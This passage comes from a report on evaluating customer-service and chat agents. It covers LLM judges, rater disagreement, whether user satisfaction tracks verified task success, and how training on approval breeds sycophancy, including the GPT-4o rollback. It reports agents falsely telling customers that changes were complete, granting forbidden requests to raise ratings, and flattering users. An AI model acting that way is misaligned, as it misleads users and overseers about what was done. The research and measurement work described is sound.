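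For most norms, a judge should receive the full conversation up to the reply it is scoring, a numbered list of what the agent has promised or stated, and the policy and tool records needed to check those statements. It shouldn't see later turns, because a customer's later anger could lead it to mark down a reply that was reasonable at the time. Repair and the conversation as a whole should be scored separately, since judging them requires the ending. To test whether conversation length affects the judge, the evaluator can plant the same breach at turn 5 of some conversations and turn 45 of others, then compare how often the judge detects it.

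### When raters disagree

Two people may disagree about a reply because the question they are asked about it is unclear or because they hold different norms. Shaikh and colleagues ran into the first problem when three of them labelled conversations. Much of their early disagreement was about whether a question was a clarification request or a follow-up. They discussed the categories, labelled the conversations again and reached an average kappa of 0.71.

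Discussion can't resolve every disagreement. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that not everyone shares the norms in their test, and that an informed adult may want to set some aside, for example to role-play. Two users who understand "flattery" in the same way may still disagree about whether a chatbot's compliments are manipulative or kind. Making them agree on a label would hide a real difference between them.

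Correlations alone are often not enough to tell whether raters disagree because of random error or because they hold different standards. In the clinical audit, 27 clinicians rated individual turns, and their ratings correlated at 0.41 with one another and 0.49 with the LLM judge's scores. If the clinicians shared one standard and applied it with random errors, the judge's correlation with that standard would be about 0.77. But if they belonged to two schools of thought about, say, when reassurance becomes harmful, there would be no single standard for the judge to match. Some simple tests help distinguish these cases.

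| Test | Result if the rubric is vague | Result if people dispute the norm |
|---|---|---|
| Ask the same rater again a few weeks later | She often changes her answer | She gives the same answer |
| Add definitions and examples | Disagreement shrinks | Disagreement remains |
| Ask for reasons | Raters understood the question differently | Raters agree on what happened but not on whether it was acceptable |
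| Compare groups of raters | No pattern | Answers may differ by country, age or role |

If the rubric is vague, the evaluator should rewrite it, have new raters apply it independently, and report agreement before and after. Until agreement improves, the evaluator shouldn't use the score to decide which agent is better.

An average rating is misleading when people disagree about a norm. If half of all raters call a reply too familiar, all the raters may be unsure, or everyone in one country may object and nobody in another. The report should give the share of each group that thought the reply broke the norm, along with the number of raters. A company still has to choose which norm its agent will follow, and it can score the agent against that norm as long as it states its choice and which users are likely to object.

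## Testing whether satisfaction tracks task success

Ratings are cheaper to collect than verified outcomes, so a company may treat a customer's satisfaction as evidence that the agent completed the task. An evaluator can test that assumption on conversations that have both a rating and a verified outcome.

### A formula from 1997

In 1997, Walker, Litman and colleagues at AT&T proposed *PARADISE*, a method for evaluating agents that people talk to, such as a telephone service for train times. It models satisfaction as task success minus the costs of the dialogue:

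$$\text{performance} = \alpha\,N(\kappa) - \sum_i w_i\,N(c_i)$$

Here κ is a kappa coefficient that measures how often the agent and the user exchanged the right facts, such as the departure city, corrected for chance. Each c is a cost, such as the number of utterances used to repair misunderstandings. N puts κ and the costs on the same scale by subtracting each one's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. The evaluator finds the weights α and w by surveying users and fitting the formula to their satisfaction with linear regression. She can then use the formula to predict satisfaction without further surveys.

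Walker and colleagues illustrated the method with invented results for 16 users of two agents. Agent A confirmed every detail and had the higher task success, with an average kappa of 0.83 compared with 0.66 for agent B. But its dialogues averaged 27 repair utterances, compared with 10 for B. The fitted weights were 0.40 for success and 0.78 for repairs, so agent B scored higher overall despite its lower task success.

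They warned against applying the weights from one agent or task to another. According to the *Survey on Evaluation Methods for Dialogue Systems* (2019), later experiments showed that the method could not distinguish between different groups of users.

In other software, task success and satisfaction were only weakly linked. Hornbæk and Law (2007), in *Meta-Analysis of Correlations Among Usability Measures*, obtained the raw data of 73 studies and found an average correlation of 0.16 between users' accuracy and their satisfaction, which means that accuracy accounted for less than 3% of the variation in satisfaction. Yet an earlier review that they cite found that in about three-quarters of 57 studies, users preferred the system they performed better with. Both findings can be true because the average rating across many users can favour the better system even when one user's rating is a poor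 guide to how well that user performed.

### Satisfied readers and failed tasks

*GAUGE*, a 2026 paper by Bodhwani, Tran and Wei at Amazon, tested whether user satisfaction tracks task success in current agents. The team ran 14 models on τ²-bench's retail and airline tasks with simulated customers. Most models ran at two randomness settings, which made 25 agents and about 3,700 transcripts. The benchmark's automatic check marked each transcript as a pass or fail.

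Three people who didn't know the outcomes rated 150 transcripts from 1 to 7. Their ratings agreed well (Krippendorff's alpha 0.79). Of the 40 conversations rated at least 5, which counted as satisfying, 23 (57.5%) had failed.

Of the conversations that the panel found satisfying, 57.5% had failed, almost the same as the 57.3% failure rate of the whole sample. Among the 110 conversations that the panel did not find satisfying, 63 (57.3%) had failed. The panel's satisfaction therefore didn't help predict the outcome. If only 10% of the sample had failed, equally uninformative ratings would have produced about 10% failures among the satisfying conversations. The panel's ratings of respect, clarity, helpfulness and willingness to return predicted the outcome no better.

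In one of these conversations, a customer asked how many T-shirt options the shop had and asked to change all his pending T-shirt orders to a purple one. The agent listed the options and told him both modifications were complete. The panel gave it 5.5 out of 7, but one pending order had never changed.

Only 40 of the 150 conversations were satisfying, so the difference in failure rates between them and the rest has a margin of error of about 18 points either way. The correlation between satisfaction and task success across all 150 is stronger evidence. It was −0.147, with a 95% interval of roughly −0.30 to 0.01, so a substantial positive link in this sample is unlikely.

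The sample is unusual, however. It appears to come from a separate set of conversations in which one model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, ran at 12 settings, four of them deliberately broken. The panel gave three of the broken settings its lowest average ratings. The fourth stopped the agent after six steps, so it completed no tasks, yet its average rating of 4.64 was the second highest of the 12. The panel saw helpful messages until the transcript ended, but a real customer would have noticed that the task was never completed.

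Satisfaction averaged 4.17 overall in the working settings and 3.35 in the broken ones. Since the broken ones almost always failed, that difference alone would produce a positive correlation between success and satisfaction. The overall correlation was negative, so the panel must have tended to rate the working agents' failures above their successes.

Correct refusals could explain this, because they pass the check but disappoint the customer. The figures below, for 200 of the airline's customers, are invented.

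| Request | Outcome | Conversations | Satisfied customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy allows it | Pass: agent does it | 80 | 70 |
| Policy allows it | Fail | 20 | 5 |
| Policy forbids it | Pass: agent refuses | 70 | 10 |
| Policy forbids it | Fail: agent grants it | 30 | 28 |

Satisfied customers' conversations failed less often than average when the request was allowed and more often when it was forbidden. Among allowed requests, 7% of satisfied customers' conversations failed, compared with 20% overall. Among forbidden requests, 74% failed, compared with 30% overall. Satisfaction looks useless as a guide to success when the two kinds of request are combined, because 33 of the 113 satisfied customers (29%) had conversations that failed, compared with 25% of all customers. Bodhwani and colleagues' panel results may also combine two opposite relationships, which an evaluator could check by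 separating the tasks that call for a refusal.

The panel's setup also weakened any link between satisfaction and task success. The three readers saw only the messages, without the tool calls, and had to rate "the feeling of being served, not the mechanics". Their ratings are evidence about the agent's manner, but don't show how a customer would feel after finding that the agent hadn't changed her order.

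### A judge that sees the tool calls

Bodhwani and colleagues also had Claude Opus 4.8 score all the transcripts in two roles. As a supervisor, it received the customer's goal, the agent's tool calls, and rules such as confirming before any change, and it had to put policy and task resolution first. As a shopper, it received only the messages and reported how the conversation felt.

Of the 1,460 conversations that the supervisor judge accepted, 20.0% had failed, compared with 32.7% of those the shopper accepted and 40.2% of all conversations. The supervisor judge's AUC was 0.73. The shopper's was 0.49, which is no better than guessing.

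The supervisor's 20.0% and the panel's 57.5% come from different samples, so comparing them directly would be misleading. The supervisor accepted 63 of the panel's 150 conversations, and 30 of those 63 (47.6%) had failed, compared with 64% of the 87 it didn't accept. It did better than the panel on the same conversations, but it was far from halving the failure rate. It also gave the T-shirt conversation 7 out of 7, although it had access to the tool calls.

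Bodhwani and colleagues conclude that a judge's reliability depends more on its access to evidence than on its capability. The comparison doesn't quite show this, since the supervisor and the shopper also answered different questions. Asking the same question with and without the tool calls would isolate the effect of the evidence.

### Good rankings and close calls

Agents with higher average scores from the supervisor judge also tended to have higher task success. Across the 25 agents, the Spearman correlation between the two was 0.94 when Sonnet 4.5 played the customers and 0.93 when GPT-5.4 did.

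But the agents' success rates ran from 28% to 87%, and over a range that wide even a poor measure of success can rank agents well. The shopper's scores, for example, didn't separate successes from failures within the transcripts, yet the averages that Bodhwani and colleagues list for each agent correlate at about 0.84 with task success. Averaging over roughly 150 conversations removes much of the noise in single scores, and the stronger models were both more pleasant and more successful. A score can therefore have high ranking validity without having construct validity as a measure of success.

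The range also hides that the supervisor's preference tracks success less closely when two agents have similar success rates, as they usually do when a company is choosing between versions. When the rates differed by at least 10 points, the supervisor preferred the less successful agent in only 2 of 211 pairs. When they differed by less, it did so in 27 of 87 pairs (31%, 95% interval 12% to 50%).

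Some of those 27 choices may not have been mistakes. Most agents' success rates have a standard error of 3 or 4 points, so many of the smaller gaps could be due to chance. For example, Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded on 87% of tasks at one setting and GPT-5.5 on 84%, but the judge ranked GPT-5.5 first. Their order by success might well reverse on a new set of tasks.

The average of four judges still chose the less successful agent in 31% of close pairs, because the judges tended to make the same choices. Leaving pairs unranked when their score difference could be due to chance cut the error rate to 14.8%, but this excluded half or more of the close pairs.

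### Which customers and which judge

Simulated customers' personalities also changed the results. Bodhwani and colleagues wrote six personalities, including a cooperative, a rude and a distracted customer, and kept the facts of each request the same. On retail tasks, average success across the 12 settings of Sonnet 4.5 fell from 47% with the benchmark's usual customer to 27% with the six personalities. The shopper's average satisfaction ranged from 3.5 to 5.4 depending on the personality. Agents succeeded equally often with anxious customers and sceptical bargainers (38%), but the two groups' satisfaction differed by 1.2 points. A company's ratings could therefore change by that much because its customers became more anxious, even if its agent worked as well as before. Comparing two agents' ratings fairly requires the same mix of customers for both.

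The choice of judge matters too, since a judge may favour models from its own developer. To measure this self-preference, Bodhwani and colleagues compared two judges, Opus 4.8 from Anthropic and GPT-5.5 from OpenAI:

$$(\text{Opus} - \text{GPT})_{\text{Claude agents}} - (\text{Opus} - \text{GPT})_{\text{other agents}} = 0.75$$

Each bracket is the average difference between the two judges' scores on the seven-point scale. Subtracting the second bracket removes any general difference in how strictly the judges score. For example, if Opus scored other companies' agents 0.6 points higher than GPT-5.5 did, it scored Claude agents about 1.35 points higher than GPT-5.5 did.

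Bodhwani and colleagues attribute the 0.75 points to Opus's self-preference, but GPT-5.5 being too harsh on Claude agents would produce the same number. That seems to be at least part of the explanation, because the six Claude agents had an average rank of 5.5 by task success, 7.7 by Opus's scores and 10.5 by GPT-5.5's. Both judges ranked the three GPT agents above every Claude agent. The paper's advice to calibrate against a judge from another company is sensible when no verified outcomes are available. Here, though, replacing Opus with GPT-5.5 would have moved the Claude agents further from their rank by task success.

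### Calibrating a cheap score

No score was reliable everywhere, so Bodhwani and colleagues recommend occasionally auditing easily obtained scores against verified outcomes to find out where they can be trusted. Between audits, the company uses each score only where the last audit found it reliable. It should audit again when the judge, the simulated customer or the set of candidates changes, or when a contest is close.

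A free score that records only whether the conversation ended normally tracked success slightly better than the supervisor judge on the deliberately broken agents (correlations of 0.87 and 0.80). But among the 25 ordinary agents, 96.5% of the 1,485 failed conversations had ended normally. The score is therefore useful for detecting agents that stop halfway, but it misses nearly all other failures.

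Correcting a score with a formula worked less well. Reweighting the personalities to fit human ratings raised the judge's correlation with success from 0.71 to 0.80, but the correlation fell to 0.68 on a personality left out of the fitting. PARADISE's warning about reusing weights also applies here.

### When the participants judge success

Readers might miss what a customer would notice, so it helps to ask people who took part. Zhou and colleagues had participants play τ-bench customers and asked them after each conversation whether the agent had completed the task. Participants judged the agent successful in 70.6% of the conversations that failed the automatic check, and unsuccessful or only partly successful in 33% of those that passed.

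Of the 495 conversations, 180 (36%) had failed by the automatic check. Based on the percentages, participants judged about 338 conversations successful, but 127 of these (38%) had failed. Their verdicts therefore predicted the automatic result no better than the panel's ratings did in the Amazon study. Their quality ratings barely tracked it either.

| | Bodhwani and colleagues' panel | Zhou and colleagues' participants |
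|---|---|---|
| Who judged | Three readers | People who played the customer |
| What they judged | How the service felt | Whether the task was done |
| Conversations | 150 | 495 |
| Failures among all conversations | 57.3% | 36% |
| Failures among those they approved | 57.5% | 38% |
| Main weakness | Some agents were deliberately broken | The check may be wrong, or the participant |

The participants' study is larger, and its participants answered a direct question about success, so the instruction to rate feelings can't explain its result. But when a participant and the check disagree, either may be right.

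Errors in the answer key account for some of the disagreement. Zhou and colleagues used the original τ-bench, and audits have since listed problems in 24 of its 50 airline tasks. Zhou and colleagues note that every simulator and participant faced the same tasks, which makes their comparison of simulators with people fairer, but errors in the key still affect how often people agree with it. Those 24 tasks account for only 72 of the 495 conversations, while participants disagreed with the check on about 231. Unless the retail keys also have many errors, most of the disagreement has other causes.

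Participants' own mistakes are a likely explanation. If someone overlooks part of their instructions and asks for the wrong exchange, the conversation fails the check even though the agent did what they asked. Seshadri and colleagues attributed most τ-bench failures with human users to the user alone. Their agent was a different model, but if the share was similar here, the agent did what it was asked in many of the 127 conversations.

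Refusals also make the 33% harder to interpret. Participants could answer that the task had not been completed because of a policy that the agent clearly explained, and 81% of the conversations with that answer passed the check. When they passed, the participant's answer was consistent with the check, but a count of "unsuccessful" conversations may treat them as disagreements.

Some participants were probably misled, like the customer with the T-shirts, but nobody has counted how many. Bodhwani and colleagues also did not test whether people would agree with their automatic check. Random errors in the check would make a real link between satisfaction and task success look weaker, but would not erase it. If 10% of its verdicts were wrong, regardless of satisfaction, a true 20-point difference in failure rates would look like 16 points. Errors concentrated in certain tasks, such as those that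 call for a refusal, could distort the result more.

### Coding benchmarks and completed sales

Chen and colleagues, who developed PULSE, compared their users' star ratings with results on seven coding benchmarks. GPT-5 beat Claude Sonnet 4 on six of the seven, but users preferred Claude on four of the seven matching types of task. This mismatch might be surprising, because programmers can inspect an agent's work more easily than an airline's customer can, and their satisfaction could therefore follow success more closely.

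On three types of task, the model with the higher benchmark score received lower ratings. The disagreement was largest for writing code from scratch, where GPT-5 scored 19 points higher on the benchmark but its ratings were 17.9% lower. Chen and colleagues call the overall pattern an anti-correlation, but the seven pairs of differences they list have a correlation of about +0.30, and seven pairs are too few to show reliably whether the relationship is positive or negative.

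Each comparison of ratings is also uncertain. Chen and colleagues required at least 35 ratings per group. With 35 for each model, and ratings that typically vary by about 1.2 stars, only a difference of about 14% or more could be distinguished from chance. Two of the seven differences exceed that, one for writing code from scratch and the other for repairing automated build and test systems. On the repair tasks, users preferred GPT-5 by 24%, and it also scored higher on the benchmark. The overall result shows that a company choosing a model by benchmark could have chosen the one its users liked less. It doesn't show that satisfied programmers had received broken code, because the benchmarks tested the models on other people's tasks.

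Evaluators can also verify whether a conversation led to a sale. *Criterion Validity of LLM-as-Judge for Business Outcomes in Conversational Commerce*, by a different team (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026), tested whether an LLM judge's scores were related to sales. Criterion validity is how well a score predicts an outcome outside the test. The study used 60 conversations from a Chinese matchmaking service, in which human salespeople dealt with parents seeking partners for their adult children. Twenty-five of the conversations had led to a payment. The judge scored seven qualities from 1 to 5.

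| Score | Correlation with a sale |
|---|---|
| Finding out what the customer needs | 0.368 |
| Judging when to press on and when to wait | 0.354 |
| Remembering what the customer said | 0.018 |
| Weighted average of all seven | 0.272 |

The overall score correlated less strongly with sales than its two best parts did, probably because it included qualities unrelated to sales. With only 60 conversations, however, the difference between 0.368 and 0.272 could easily be due to chance. Reweighting the score raised its correlation to 0.351. When the team fitted the weights on three-quarters of the conversations and tested them on the rest, the correlation averaged 0.294 and varied widely between rounds.

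The judge also read finished conversations, and a parent's keenness to buy may make a salesperson look well paced. An earlier pilot included AI agents, but it can't settle whether the results extend to them. Humans made all three sales in its 14 conversations, so it couldn't separate the effect of a quality from other differences between humans and AI. For example, the AI agents scored higher for memory but sold nothing, which made a good memory look bad for sales.

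A sale does not always mean that the customer did well. In a set of successful sales conversations from the same service, half showed trust problems after the purchase, and 43% mentioned a refund. To find out whether the agent helped the customer, an evaluator needs to measure a customer outcome, such as whether she kept the service.

### Repeating the test

A company can run the comparison on its own agent.

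1. Draw conversations at random from ordinary use, and get the user's own rating and a verified outcome for each. Record whether the correct outcome was to do what the user asked or to refuse. If a failure would only become visible later, ask for a second rating then.

2. Compare the failure rate of satisfied users' conversations with that of the rest, separately for allowed and forbidden requests. To have a good chance of detecting a difference between 30% and 40%, the evaluator needs about 350 conversations in each group.

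3. Read 50 conversations that failed but satisfied the user and 50 that passed but didn't. Sort them into errors in the check, mistakes by the user, correct refusals and cases in which the agent misled the user. Correct the faulty checks everywhere, including in conversations where the rating and the outcome agreed, and repeat the comparison.

4. Give every agent the same tasks and the same mix of customers. Rank the agents by average satisfaction and by task success, and count the reversals separately for close and distant pairs. Treat a pair as unresolved if its difference in success is within the margin of error.

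5. Score the same conversations with the cheap score, such as an LLM judge. Find the smallest gap between two agents' scores above which it almost always agrees with verified success. Suppose it agrees in 58 of 60 pairs whose scores differ by more than half a point, and in 25 of 40 pairs that are closer. The company could then use the judge for gaps above half a point and verify outcomes for the rest.

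6. Confirm that threshold on conversations that played no part in choosing it. Repeat the audit whenever the judge, the simulated customers or the kinds of request change.

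## When approval and trust rise while outcomes worsen

An audit of a satisfaction score covers only the agents that existed when a company ran it. If the company then trains an agent to raise the score, or keeps whichever version scores highest, satisfaction may no longer track task success for the resulting agent. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure becomes less reliable once people use it as a target.

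In the invented data for the airline's 200 customers, 93% were satisfied when the agent wrongly granted a forbidden request, compared with 14% when it refused. An agent that learned to grant every forbidden request would therefore raise satisfaction from 57% to 84% while its task success fell from 75% to 40%. Satisfaction among Bodhwani and colleagues' panel didn't predict which conversations had failed, which is another reason not to choose agents by satisfaction.

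Sycophancy, which means agreeing with or flattering a user at the expense of accuracy or of her interests, is the clearest case. It pleases the person who gives the rating, and she often can't tell that the agreement was unwarranted. Developers commonly train a preference model to predict which responses people will like, then train the agent to write responses that the preference model rates highly. Suppose that people's ratings follow this rule:

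$$\text{rating} = \text{helpfulness} + 0.3 \times \text{agreement}$$

If the agents in an audit differ a lot in helpfulness and little in agreement, the rating will rank them well. But if a training step can raise either helpfulness by 0.1 or agreement by 1, raising agreement increases the rating three times as much. Agreeing is often easier than being right, so training on such a rating will tend to increase agreement.

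### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

The update added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward signal in training. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. The update also included newer data and changes to memory, so the ratings may explain only part of the problem.

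Before the launch, some expert testers reported that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI launched it anyway because its standard tests looked good and users in a small A/B test seemed to like the new version. None of its pre-launch tests tracked sycophancy. The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions* summarises New York Times reporting that a version called HH won the A/B tests because users returned more often, although the team responsible for the model's tone found it too sycophantic.

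User approval therefore counted twice, first as a reward in training and then as evidence for the launch. An A/B test can't detect a bias that it shares with the reward, because users who like agreement will favour the agreeable version in both. The test mattered more as a safeguard that failed, since it probably did little to shape the model. *A/B testing could lead LLMs to retain users* points out that each test supplies only one bit of information per proposed update, whereas training adjusts a model repeatedly.

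OpenAI promised to treat such behaviour as a reason to block a launch, even when A/B tests look good, and to add sycophancy tests to its review. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that for GPT-5, released in August 2025, the company also scored responses for sycophancy and used that score as a reward in training. On a fixed set of conversations, the score fell from 0.145 for GPT-4o to 0.052 for GPT-5's main model. This is weak evidence by itself, because GPT-5 was trained on the same kind of score. In early tests on real traffic, sycophancy was 69% less common in responses to free users and 75% less common in responses to paying users. This is better evidence, unless the same grader produced both results.

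OpenAI has since extended its checks to users' emotional wellbeing. Its *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) reports that work with more than 170 mental health experts cut unsatisfactory responses to people in distress by 65–80%. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes tests of emotional reliance for users under 18 and a rule that the model should not encourage users of any age to become dependent on it.

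### Advice about personal conflicts

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, March 2026) tested how sycophancy affects people in a dispute, using three experiments with 2,405 participants in total. This is a different Cheng from the author of *Cultural Compass*.

In the first experiment, 804 people each imagined themselves in one of four dilemmas adapted from a Reddit forum where readers vote on who is in the wrong. The readers had blamed the person the participant imagined being, while GPT-4o had sided with that person. Each participant then read an AI reply that either endorsed the person's actions or agreed with the Reddit readers. The second experiment, with 801 people, used the same design but told some participants that a human had written the reply. In the third, 800 people recalled a conflict from their own lives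 and discussed it with a chatbot for eight turns. One version of the chatbot endorsed users' actions about as often as leading commercial models did, and the other was not sycophantic.

The table shows how people's answers differed after sycophantic replies in the first and third experiments.

| Measure | Imagined dilemma | Live chat |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of the response | +9% | +9% |
| Intention to use the AI again | +13% | +13% |
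| Belief in being in the right | +62% | +25% |
| Willingness to repair the conflict | −28% | −10% |

Trust also rose, by 6–9%. In the second experiment, participants became 21% less willing to repair the conflict by apologising, taking the initiative to improve the situation or changing their own behaviour. Whether they thought the reply came from a person made no difference. In letters to the other person, 75% of participants apologised or admitted fault after a critical reply, compared with 50% after a sycophantic one.

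In this case, satisfaction and trust rose while conflict resolution fell. An evaluator who asked users only about quality, trust and intention to return would have preferred the sycophantic version on all three.

The size of the effect is less certain, because Cheng and colleagues compared endorsement with disapproval. They had no neutral condition because they had found that people often took neutral replies as approval. Some of the gap may therefore come from criticism making people more willing to apologise. They also measured intentions, so they don't know how many participants made peace.

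In the live chats, nobody established who was at fault, and a participant who had done nothing wrong owed no apology. In an earlier version of the paper, which covered two of the three experiments, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) say they deliberately asked for ambiguous conflicts with fairly low stakes. The imagined dilemmas are stronger evidence of a worse outcome, if one accepts the Reddit readers' verdicts.

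### Three weeks with a sycophantic chatbot

In *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) included a neutral chatbot and followed people for longer. Their five studies had 3,075 participants. In the first, people looked to those close to them, more than to AI, for understanding and reassurance. In the second, a sycophantic chatbot gave people more of both than a neutral one did, but its practical advice was no better. In the third, people who had talked to the sycophantic chatbot expected to need more effort to make a friend, partner or relative understand them, and felt more strongly that they had already discussed the matter enough.

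The fourth study assigned 1,364 people to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to no chatbot. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations with it about personal matters over three weeks. The sycophantic group rated its satisfaction with real-world social interactions at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for the neutral group, though it spent as much time with other people. The difference is small, since a random person from the neutral group would be more satisfied than a random person from the sycophantic group about 56% of the time.

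Ibrahim and colleagues preregistered this measure as exploratory, so the result needs repeating. The weekly surveys asked about social satisfaction, but people without a chatbot completed only the first and last, so the comparison can't show whether the sycophantic chatbot lowered satisfaction or the neutral one raised it.

The surveys after each conversation showed no harm. Throughout the three weeks, the sycophantic group found their conversations more helpful and felt better afterwards than the other groups did. The researchers found the difference in social satisfaction only because they also asked about life outside the chat.

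In a further study of 1,099 people, those who had a single conversation with a sycophantic chatbot did not blame the other person in a conflict more, or consider that person's perspective less, than those who talked to a neutral chatbot. This doesn't contradict Cheng and colleagues' results, because they asked about different things, but it adds to the suspicion that critical replies produced part of their effect.

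### How much flattery users reward

Users' approval doesn't keep rising as flattery increases. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) used instructions to make GPT-5.4-mini objective, mildly sycophantic or strongly sycophantic, and left a baseline version without them. In one study, 200 people each discussed three policy questions, such as a four-day working week, with one of the four versions.

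On five-point scales, participants rated the objective version 3.76 for satisfaction and 3.73 for trust, compared with 4.41 and 4.26 for the baseline. The table shows satisfaction, adjusted for differences between participants, alongside results from a separate test in which a simulated user repeatedly pressed the model to accept a wrong answer.

| Version | Correct answers after pressure | Satisfaction compared with objective |
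|---|---|---|
| Objective | 81.9% | – |
| Baseline | 59.6% | +0.64 |
| Mildly sycophantic | 44.7% | +0.47 |
| Strongly sycophantic | 8.7% | +0.52 |

The baseline did at least as well with users as either sycophantic version, so users don't simply reward flattery. But the baseline was already agreeable. On one benchmark with two possible answers, it took the user's side 72% of the time, compared with 55% for the objective version. In Ibrahim and colleagues' fifth study, 54.6% of people who tried all three chatbots chose the sycophantic one. The two results may not conflict, because the researchers had removed validating language from their neutral chatbot, which probably made it less agreeable than an ordinary assistant.

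*Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (Yu and Rau, 2026) similarly found that trust and perceived competence rose and then fell as replies became more validating. Training on approval might therefore avoid extreme flattery, but it could still produce behaviour that is far from the most accurate. In Naveed and Fain's results, the version with the highest satisfaction was 22 percentage points less accurate under pressure than the objective one.

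These results don't show that people knowingly prefer wrong answers, because Naveed and Fain measured accuracy and approval in different tasks, and the policy questions had no correct answer. The objective version may also have scored lower because of how it expressed disagreement. In a second study, 198 people used the four versions to improve emails, and the final emails hardly differed in quality. Naveed and Fain found a gap between approval and accuracy, but no harm to people's work.

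### Scoring sycophancy without rewarding coldness

A developer could lower an agent's sycophancy score by making it curt, so Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026), in *FIGS*, score sycophancy separately from warranted empathy. In one of their examples, a team lead suspects that a colleague missed a deadline on purpose and wants help drafting a complaint. A good reply shows empathy by acknowledging her frustration, but avoids sycophancy by pointing out that a missed deadline doesn't prove intent.

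The benchmark has 500 scenarios, 390 for sycophancy and 110 for empathy. In each, a simulated user talks to the agent for ten turns (five messages and five replies), adapting to what the agent writes. An LLM judge scores the whole conversation from 1 to 4 on each quality, and anything above 1 is a failure. One sycophancy rule requires the agent to resist pressure when the user offers no new evidence, and another requires it to change its position when the user supplies evidence, so that a stubborn agent doesn't pass as honest.

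Pulipaka and colleagues tested eight models with an ordinary prompt and with one that put accuracy first. They also tested four of the models with a balanced prompt. These are the failure rates for two models that received all three prompts.

| Model and prompt | Sycophancy | Empathy |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, ordinary | 64.4% | 5.5% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, accuracy first | 7.4% | 41.8% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, balanced | 24.9% | 0.9% |
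| GPT-6 Astra, ordinary | 27.4% | 0.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra, accuracy first | 3.1% | 15.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra, balanced | 8.2% | At most 0.9% |

Measuring sycophancy alone would favour the accuracy prompt and miss its drawback. The balanced prompt largely avoided that drawback, but Pulipaka and colleagues tuned it to their own scoring rules, so it may work less well elsewhere. The judge placed 94% of sycophancy failures after the first reply, so a single-question test would have missed them.

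The judge agreed with people about as well as people agreed with one another. But the failure rates don't show how common sycophancy is in ordinary use, because the scenarios are deliberately difficult. Pulipaka and colleagues built two versions of each and, when DeepSeek V4.1 Flash failed only one, kept the one it failed. This also puts DeepSeek at a disadvantage against the other seven models. The benchmark doesn't cover agents that use tools, so the airline would still have to check its agent's promises against its policy and database.

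### Pairing approval with other evidence

An evaluator can pair each approval score with a check that flattery alone can't improve.

| Approval score | Check to pair with it |
|---|---|
| Satisfaction after a refusal | Did the agent state the policy correctly? |
| Trust | How often do users accept the agent's wrong answers? |
| Rating of advice about a conflict | Does the agent side with whoever is asking? |
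| Intention to return | Did the agent solve the first problem? |

The third check is useful because most personal conflicts have no known correct verdict. Naveed and Fain described each of 1,591 conflicts from both sides. The strongly sycophantic version cleared both parties of blame in 63% of conflicts, compared with 25% for the baseline and 19% for the objective version. Sometimes nobody is at fault, so the right rate isn't zero, but a sharp rise from one version to the next would be a warning.

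When choosing between versions of an agent, a minimum standard for task success is safer than an average of task success and satisfaction, because an average lets high satisfaction make up for failed tasks. Suppose the current agent succeeds on 80% of tasks, version B on 79% and version C on 70%, and users like C best and the current agent least. A company that will accept a loss of no more than 2 percentage points should choose B, once it has tested enough conversations to rule out a larger loss.

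Some harms appear only after the user has rated the conversation. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, searched 1.5 million conversations with Claude for ones that might distort users' beliefs or values, or lead them to act against their values. Severe cases were rare, and the most common kind occurred in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations. But in a separate set of user-rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential for such harm received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than usual. Some users later regretted sending messages the AI had drafted, with comments such as "it wasn't me".

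An evaluator could record that regret with a delayed follow-up. Two weeks after the agent gives advice about a conflict, the evaluator could ask a random sample of users whether they acted on it, whether they are on speaking terms with the other person, and whether they would want the same advice again. Adding this step to Cheng and colleagues' live-chat experiment would show whether less willingness to repair a conflict leads to fewer reconciliations.

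These checks can become targets too. Pulipaka and colleagues warn that training on their judge would teach a model to satisfy the judge's reading of ten rules. Developers should therefore keep some checks out of training and use them only to decide whether to launch, preferably with a different judge and some human readers. They should also take testers' doubts seriously, since OpenAI's testers noticed something that the company's measurements had missed.

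### Whether users are entitled to the manner they prefer

A critic might object that adults are entitled to an agreeable assistant if they want one, and that a company should not overrule their ratings. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement about the withdrawal, OpenAI acknowledges that no single default can suit all of the 500 million people who then used ChatGPT each week. Newgas recalls in *Adam Newgas's Shortform* that many users complained when GPT-5 became less sycophantic and asked for the old model back, though he thinks lower usage limits and weaker models caused much of the anger. Sharma and colleagues also allow that high ratings for conversations in which users hand over their decisions may reflect a real wish to defer.

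The objection is persuasive about tone. In Cheng and colleagues' first experiment, warm replies affected people's judgements no differently from machine-like ones. The verdict in the reply changed their minds, so an agent can be as friendly as the user likes and still tell her she was wrong.

That reasoning is less persuasive when applied to what the agent tells her. Someone who asks for encouragement before a job interview knows what she is getting, but one who asks who was right in an argument wants a judgement and may mistake agreement for one. Participants in Cheng and colleagues' study often described the sycophantic AI as "objective" or "fair". The other person in the argument also has a stake in the answer and didn't choose the agent's manner. The airline's customer can reasonably ask for a chattier agent, but her preferences don't change the fee rule.

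Ibrahim and colleagues doubt that letting users pick a personality will be enough, since most people in their fifth study chose the sycophantic chatbot after trying the alternatives. But the chatbots were unlabeled, so the study doesn't show what people would choose if they knew the difference. An evaluator could tell users how often each version abandons a correct answer under pressure, let them choose, and ask them again a month later. If they still preferred the agreeable version for matters that affect only themselves, the company would have little reason to overrule them.

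## Reporting social scores and task success together

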